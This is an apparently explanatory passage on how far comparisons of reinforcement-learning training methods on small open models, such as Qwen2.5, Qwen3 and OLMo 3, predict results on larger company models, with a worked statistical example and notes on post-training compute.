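The largest AI companies don't release their base models, so outside researchers can't test methods on them. Results on small open models can suggest which methods to try on these models, but they only weakly predict how well those methods will work.

In the five-model example, suppose that method A beats method B by an average of 5 points. The standard error of this average is 1.8 points, and the gap varies between models with a standard deviation of 4 points. The prediction for one new model therefore has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, there is about a 13% chance that B will be better on the next model.

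That figure would be too optimistic for a model very different from the five in the study. A company's model may be hundreds of times larger, with longer pretraining, more mid-training and different tuning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, whose author also worked on the random-reward study, argues that academic experiments use far less compute than the leading companies do. Its author guesses, without direct evidence, that training after pretraining took 1–3% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 and 10–30% for o3.

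If the guess is roughly right, small experiments may mostly show how to bring out abilities a model already has, while much longer training could also teach new ones. A crude reward that works nearly as well as a correct one over 300 steps might fall far behind in a long run. Some small-model findings should carry over better to large models. At any model size, a group of answers that all earn the same reward gives GRPO no training signal, and a poor prompt can lower a model's score before tuning.

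Newer open models have begun to replace Qwen2.5, though coverage is still limited. The 2026 studies by Clay, Yan, Sinha, Tice and their colleagues all included Qwen3 or OLMo 3 models, but none tuned several methods equally on several of the newer families.

Results on the newer models already suggest that conclusions from older models may not hold for them. Qwen3-8B never learned to produce the film quote without help in Clay and colleagues' main experiment, although the older Qwen2-7B did. Companies can check this more directly by running a shortlist of methods on smaller models they have pretrained on their own data. Outsiders would need the companies to release those models or publish the comparisons.
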